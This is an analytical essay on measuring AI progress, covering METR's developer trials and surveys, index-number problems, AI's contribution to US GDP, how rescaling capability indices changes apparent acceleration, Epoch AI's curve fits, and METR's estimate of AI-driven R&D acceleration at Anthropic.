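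Revenue can also rise without any change in the models, for example when a developer gets enough chips to serve more customers. Revenue does set a rough lower limit on what customers expect to gain, since few would knowingly pay more than the service is worth to them. The true value could be far higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median technical worker would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because the choice was hypothetical and an AI model had estimated the salaries.

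Spending on AI is an equally poor guide to what people produce with it. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Research output is unlikely to have grown nearly that much in a month.

### Developer trials

A randomised trial can isolate AI's effect on productivity by letting chance decide when people may use it. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes one that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When allowed AI, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

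METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first one. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

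Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone does not establish a speedup. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than these estimates suggest, because many of them no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

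The measured time saving can be much smaller if developers hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that suit AI best, the total for the remaining six falls from 60 hours to 47, a saving of 22%.

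Other problems are harder to correct for. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR concludes that the trial is only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. The 349 technical workers in METR's survey, which ran from February to April 2026, reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. Those developers were not the people surveyed, but they had overestimated their own speed.

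The gap between impressions and results is even wider at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. One person's speedup may not carry over to a whole company. METR's estimate also relies partly on Anthropic's composite index, so it depends on how that index spaces its points.

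### Which tasks and whose prices

People report larger gains in speed than in value partly because AI changes which tasks they do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI halves the time each piece of code takes, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pieces of code a day.

| Tasks compared | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain |
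|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 4 pieces of code) | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| New tasks (4 documents, 8 pieces of code) | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

The gain in value lies between these figures if the engineer chooses tasks sensibly. If the value of a day's work is the geometric mean of the number of documents and the number of pieces of code, the gain is 41%. The range widens as AI improves. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the gains are 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

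*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work whose time savings greatly exceed its added value, such as a polished dashboard that nobody would have built by hand. Toby Ord criticised the paper's assumptions about how people value different tasks. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, Cunningham and Whitfill replied that the main result also holds under broader assumptions.

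Economists have studied the same difficulty in price statistics for a century and call it the index-number problem. Suppose the price of an AI service falls tenfold and its use rises fivefold, while the rest of a small economy stays the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI service | $10 | $1 | −90% |
| Units used | 10 | 50 | +400% |
| Spending on the AI service | $100 | $50 | −50% |
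| Spending on everything else | $900 | $900 | 0% |
| Total spending | $1,000 | $950 | −5% |
| Total output at year 1 prices | $1,000 | $1,400 | +40% |
| Total output at year 2 prices | $910 | $950 | +4% |

Everyone agrees that people use five times as much of the AI service, but there is disagreement about how much this adds to total output, because statisticians have to choose a price at which to value each unit. The 40 extra units are worth $400 at the old price and $40 at the new price.

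US statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives 21% growth here, and link the results from year to year. This is a reasonable compromise, but it involves a choice of weights, as a composite score does. Although a dollar is a natural unit, comparing real output over time still requires such a convention. Statisticians must also judge whether a unit from a new model is the same product as a unit from an old one. If they decided that each year 2 unit was worth two year 1 units, growth at year 1 prices would be 90% instead of 40%.

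### AI's share of national output

Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in 2025 range from 92% to zero, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. The main dispute is over imports. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from Asia. GDP counts only domestic production, so a $10 billion data centre with $7 billion of imported equipment adds about $3 billion to GDP.

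The lower estimates subtract these imports, which is the right method for this question. Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025* attributes the figure in its title to the Goldman Sachs economist Jan Hatzius, and also gives the analyst Joseph Politano's estimate that AI contributed 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2% growth.

Estimates for 2026 are higher. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) attributed a third of growth to AI. The latest estimate, by Torsten Slok, appeared in November in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. His 1.3 points would be 38% of the 3.4% annual growth rate that The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports for the third quarter. About a third is the best current figure for AI's contribution,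 but it is probably too high if it doesn't fully subtract imports. Chip imports helped push the trade deficit close to a record in the third quarter.

Slok's estimate concerns investment, which is weak evidence of what AI can do. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if the models run there never do any useful work. The investment shows that companies expect AI to be valuable.

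The effect of using AI should appear in productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge this effect to be small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute the change mostly to factors that predate generative AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas was more optimistic in March 2026, when he saw signs of gains from AI in newly revised data. National totals alone can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show what caused the growth.

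AI sales are also still small compared with the economy. The $100 billion that Todd counts would be about 0.3% of US GDP even if Americans bought all of it.

### Economic growth as a benchmark

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed a more demanding test in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He dismissed companies' claims to have reached artificial general intelligence as "benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, and raising that to 10% would cut the time it takes to double from 23 years to about seven.

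This benchmark's strengths are that developers can't train a model on the answers and that growth that fast would matter to everyone, whatever caused it. Lewis defends economic measures on similar grounds and considers them perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress. A doubling of unemployment would clearly matter, whereas it is hard to say whether anyone should care about an ECI of 300. The price customers will pay for a better model also shows how much they value the improvement, though not how much more capable the model is. Lewis accepts that the economic series diverge, with AI companies' revenue growing roughly exponentially while effects on employment are hard to find.

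Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval because they consider adoption rates and GDP growth to be lagging indicators. Electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies and regulators had to change how they worked. A model could therefore be able to transform an industry long before any national statistic changed. Growth also has other causes. China's economy grew by at least 10% a year from 2003 to 2007, before large language models existed.

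Experts disagree widely about how much growth to expect from AI. Wan and colleagues contrast economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add 0.9% to 1.6% to GDP over a decade with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's view that it could enable growth of 10% to 20% a year. Ten years of growth at 10% would make an economy 2.6 times as large. Nadella's benchmark would eventually distinguish between these forecasts, but a missed target would not show whether the models were too weak or companies had been slow to use them.

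Lewis's argument is convincing if the goal is to measure what AI has done to people's lives so far. But a government deciding whether a new model is safe to release needs to know what the model could do, and GDP figures come too late for that.

### Reading a flat or rising series

A flat economic measure doesn't set an upper limit on AI capability if another step in production could be holding output back. In the Harvard study, 95% of the companies had introduced coding agents, but agents made only 10.8% of proposed changes, and people still did most of the reviewing. The flat number of finished tasks is therefore weak evidence that the models were poor programmers. The evidence would be stronger if agents wrote most of the code, review was no longer slow, and companies still finished no more tasks than before.

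A rise in revenue, productivity or national output shows growth in AI capability only to the extent that nothing else explains it. If a company's revenue triples because twice as many customers each spend 50% more, better models might explain both changes, but so might advertising and habit. Even a rise in productivity could come from people getting better at using a model they have had for a year.

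Evaluators could separate these causes by keeping the tools and training the same and changing only the model. For each task, they could randomly assign developers either a 2025 model or a current one, then compare the value of the finished work. Developers who refuse to work without AI might agree to this, because they would have a model either way. The difference in value would show what the newer model adds for those developers and tasks, but it would not provide a scale for measuring the models' capabilities.

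## Detecting acceleration when the scale can be changed

Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up depends on the scale. For example, the ECI scores of leading models rise roughly linearly while their time horizons rise exponentially, yet each metric predicts the other well.

Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion on about 60% of the models that had both scores and checked it on the rest. In minutes, it is

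time horizon = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58),

where *C* is ability on their original scale, on which one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The horizon doubles whenever *C* rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI's own figure when it launched the index was 5. The conversion explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, against a median of 62% for conversions based on a single benchmark.

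The fit is even closer for the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, where *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found an R² above 0.99. Two series that rise over time easily produce a high R², so predictions are a better test. The same analysis predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's chart shows 4 hours. The error is about half a doubling, or roughly 2 points on the index.

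Linear growth on one metric is exponential growth on the other, so "linear" and "exponential" describe the growth of capability only if we also name the scale.

### What a change of scale preserves

Suppose country P's best model gains 10 index points a year, country Q is a year behind, and the time horizon doubles with every 5 points.

| Year | P (points) | Q (points) | Gap (points) | P (minutes) | Q (minutes) | Gap (minutes) |
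|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 130 | 120 | 10 | 64 | 16 | 48 |

P leads Q by 12 months on both scales, because a monotone transformation relabels each level but doesn't change the date on which a model reaches it. Q reaches 120 points on the day it reaches 16 minutes, a year after P did.

The vertical gap between the countries stays at 10 points but grows from 3 minutes to 48. P's curve is straight in points but bends upwards in minutes. Average slopes also depend on the scale. P's gain from year 2 to year 3 is the same as its previous gain when measured in points, but four times as large when measured in minutes.

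Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists dated scores that can be used to measure leads in months. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model in the table to pass that score came 18 months later. o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and a Chinese model passed it seven months later. Rescaling the ECI cannot change these intervals, but measurement error can. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from May 2024, scored 0.3 points less than GPT-4, and counting the two as equal would cut the first lead to 14 months. An index with a different mix of tests could also rank the models differently. Even if the intervals are right, a seven-month lead may represent more capability in a year of fast progress than in a slow one.

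### Bends and seams

A sharp bend is a partial exception to the rule about slopes. If an index rises at rate *a* just before a bend and at rate *b* just after it, a smooth transformation *f* multiplies both rates by the steepness of *f* at that level, so their ratio is still *b*/*a*.

Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 130 and by 20 points a year after that. The horizon is 64 minutes when the index is at 130 and doubles every 5 points, as before.

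| Period compared on each side of the bend | Ratio of gains in points | Ratio of gains in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 20 |
| One month | 2 | 2.4 |
| One week | 2 | 2.1 |

The two scales agree only as the period approaches zero. Developers release leading models every few months, and each score has an error of several points, so in practice researchers have to compare periods of a year or more.

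The rule also requires the scale to be smooth at the bend. Suppose ability grows by 10 units a year, but a scale awards one point per unit up to 130 points and two points per unit above that. Scores will rise by 10 points a year and then by 20, solely because the scale changes at 130 points.

Natural units can also make steady progress look uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and they advise interpreting jumps in that range differently from jumps elsewhere. On a time scale that follows their curve, models whose ability grew steadily would rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then seem to slow down.

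Comparing developers who reach the same level in different years could help show whether a bend comes from a seam in the scale or from a new training method. A bend caused by the seam should appear at the same level in every developer's curve, while one caused by a new method should appear when each developer adopts it, whatever level that developer has reached.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

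Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. In the formulas below, *t* is time and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
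| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Can jump and change |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Can change once |
| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by a fixed percentage |
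| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also tried four ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

Progress accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. The reasoning split predicted all three best. It showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

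These results depend on the choice of scale. For the time horizon, which Epoch AI put on a logarithmic scale, "acceleration" means growth faster than exponential. On a linear scale of hours, even the steady trend of earlier years would have counted as acceleration. The three metrics that sped up also all get their spacing from a logistic curve, and the ECI and the maths index share several benchmarks. A smooth distortion common to all three would bend them gradually in the same direction, and a gradual bend can't be reliably distinguished from a sudden one in Epoch AI's data.

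WeirdML is useful here because its index has the same kind of logistic spacing, but its trend stayed straight. Epoch AI suggests this is because of the test's unusual limits. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. Epoch AI also cautions that the other three metrics mostly cover programming and maths, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

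### The bend of 2024

Earlier estimates had dated the acceleration to 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected lines to the abilities of leading models and found a bend in April of that year. Growth rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 ECI points to 16. Epoch AI likewise reports that the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, but that METR's time horizon accelerated by only 40%, in October 2024. If the logarithm of the horizon were an exact affine function of the ECI, both would have accelerated by the same factor in the same month.

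The size of the bend is uncertain for other reasons. METR's first hint of a faster trend in 2024 rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. When Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and they recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. The bend in the real data fell just short of their twofold threshold for detection.

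Lewis proposes that combining easy and hard tests produced some or all of the bend. METR's suite combines SWAA, whose tasks are single steps that take people seconds, with HCAST, whose tasks take minutes or hours and require many steps in a row. Requiring many steps magnifies small differences in reliability. A model that improves from 90% to 95% per step gains 5 percentage points on one-step tasks but about 25 on ten-step tasks, from 35% to 60%. If METR's formula doesn't fully account for this difference, steady progress will appear to speed up as models move from SWAA to HCAST. In the ECI, the older benchmarks would correspond to SWAA and the newer reasoning tests to HCAST.

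Several observations fit this account. The share of METR's tasks that models complete starts to rise faster at about 25%, close to where the SWAA tasks end. Newer benchmarks in the ECI have higher discrimination, as the hypothesis predicts. WeirdML has no seam, because it is a single benchmark with low discrimination, and it shows no bend. The hypothesis would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell when METR changed the model's failures on short tasks to successes, because the fitted curve could then follow HCAST's steeper decline.

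The dates are harder to reconcile with a seam in METR's suite. SWAA's tasks take people at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, more than a year before the bend. Epoch AI's study used data from 2023 onwards, so nearly all the leading models in it were past the seam. The effect could have appeared late, since a model with a 4-minute horizon still fails some very short tasks, but it should have been fading by October 2024. For the ECI, scores from models tested on both old and new benchmarks should correct for much of the effect.

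Another good explanation is that in 2024 developers began to train models heavily with reinforcement learning and let them reason at length. Scores jumped on individual tests that had not changed, which joining different tests together can't explain. On OTIS Mock AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% in June 2024 and o3-mini scored 77% the following January. The new methods probably caused a real acceleration, and changes in the tests may have exaggerated it in the ECI. Evaluators could check METR's part of the evidence by fitting the trend to HCAST tasks alone, since any remaining bend could not come from joining HCAST with SWAA.

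### Anthropic's models since October 2025

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. The main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

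METR describes the result as about two years of historical progress in one. This estimate is less reliable than a lead in months, which compares the dates on which two models reached the same level. No earlier Claude model had reached the levels of 2026, so the estimate requires extending the old trend, and extending it in a straight line gives a different forecast on the AECI than on another scale.

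The amount of acceleration a scale shows depends heavily on how its points are spaced. Suppose, in round numbers, that the AECI rose by 25 points in the 19 months before October 2025 and by 30 points in the 12 months after, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the average yearly gain in hours was about 100 times as large in the second period, and it would have been 13 times as large even if the index had kept its earlier pace. A much milder rescaling than the conversion to hours, in which the value of a point halves every 30 points, would make the two average rates almost equal.

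Some acceleration would remain on this last scale. Progress would slow for 19 months, speed up abruptly in October 2025 and then slow again, because no smooth transformation can remove a sharp bend. The case for an acceleration is therefore much stronger if the bend is sharp, but it is difficult to establish that with so few models.

Anthropic's calculations from the spring show the difficulty. The company divides the growth rate after a chosen model by the rate before it, a measure that *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the slope ratio. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. The second estimate depended heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, which came out two months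 after Opus 4.6.

At the time, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered Mythos Preview most likely a fluke or the product of an unusually large training run. Its price, about five times as high, suggested a model about five times as large. Todd doubted that AI assistance was the cause, because research also requires computing power. If AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

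Later models make it less likely that the acceleration is a fluke. METR's analysis includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Including them raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which undercuts Todd's other explanation. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty.

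METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low, which also appear in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report's opening. It could be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. In the example with round numbers, a baseline of 20 points a year instead of 16 would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.5. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further recently, and because the AECI has at times grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

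Some of METR's other evidence doesn't depend on the AECI's spacing. METR had records of algorithmic efficiency, data efficiency and training compute, and it conducted about 15 interviews. In informal polls, staff estimates of their own productivity were consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, saying this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI result, which depends on the scale, but must largely trust METR about the rest.

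Time horizons offer an outside comparison. METR's doubling time fell from 131 days (about 4.3 months) in January 2026 to about 3.6 months in November, so growth became about 1.2 times as fast. The AECI shows a larger change, but METR's figures cover all developers, leave out unreleased models and come from two different sets of tasks.

### Converting gains into compute

Another way to measure an improvement is by how much more training compute would have produced the same gain without it. Suppose an old training method scores 50 on a test with 10^24 operations and 60 with 10^25, while a new method scores 60 with 10^24. The new method gives the same gain as a tenfold increase in compute. Squaring all the scores, or applying any other monotone transformation, does not change this result, because it depends only on which runs have equal scores.

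Researchers rarely have the old-method run they need, so they estimate it from a formula. Ho and colleagues assume that

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is the return to extra compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. At that value, ten times as much compute adds about 9 ECI points.

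They then calculated *b* for leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This estimate of sixfold yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency is very uncertain, mainly because of *k*. Using the first two Llama families separately gives factors of 5 and 4, while the third, Llama 3.1, gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of other models, because a distilled model's own training compute doesn't reflect everything that went into it.

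The formula also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If new methods help large training runs more than small ones, no single yearly factor is correct for both. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

The calculation also depends on the ECI's spacing, because *k* comes from models far below the frontier. Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model in the newest family, scores about 128 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 150. Treating *k* as constant across that gap assumes that each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding the same number of points. Under this assumption, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to about 150 times as much compute. The lowest of the three values of *k* gives about 1,100 times as much, and the highest gives about 67 times.

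Direct experiments would avoid this problem. A developer could train models with last year's methods at several sizes and find the one that matches this year's model. If new methods had the same effect as a sixfold increase in compute one year and a twelvefold increase the next, that comparison would hold on every capability scale. The experiments would still measure progress in units of compute, and a sixfold increase does not necessarily add the same amount of capability each time.

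### Telling growth curves apart

Forecasts depend on whether the time horizon is growing exponentially, growing faster than that or approaching a ceiling. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential because it described their data very well (R² of at least 0.96), but they acknowledge that other curves look almost the same over a limited period. A double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows, can be made arbitrarily close to an exponential. The early part of a logistic curve also resembles an exponential, so they consider it essentially impossible to predict a plateau before the horizon starts to level off.

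For a logistic curve with ceiling *a*, the growth rate at horizon *h* is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − *h*/*a*). Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 hours and the horizon at first doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling time is still only 3.7 months when the horizon reaches 27 hours, a difference far too small for METR to detect, and it rises to 7.2 months at 500 hours.

Even the date when such a curve starts to slow depends on the scale. Measured in hours, yearly gains keep growing until the horizon reaches 500 hours, the curve's inflection point. On a logarithmic scale, the curve has no inflection point and slows from the beginning.

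*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argues for a plateau. It models the time horizon as the product of base abilities and reasoning abilities that improve separately, and compares three shapes of growth. An S-shaped curve had by far the smallest error and predicted that progress would soon level off without a major breakthrough. But the paper measured error on the same data used to fit the curves, which tends to favour flexible ones, and it acknowledges that its comparison with METR's simpler exponential isn't rigorous. By November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a shorter doubling time, so the plateau had not arrived.

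Noise makes recent changes of pace especially hard to judge. Lee points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. Even if GPT-5.2's estimate of 6 hours is treated as exact, the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from a slight decline to an 11-fold increase.

More precise data would not show whether growth will become explosive. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes growth that is faster than exponential from singular growth, which would reach infinity on a finite date. In its more realistic models, singular growth requires the time for each round of AI-driven improvement to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Observations over a finite period can't establish that this will continue. According to the paper, time horizons are also probably the wrong tool for this question,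 because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence remain finite.
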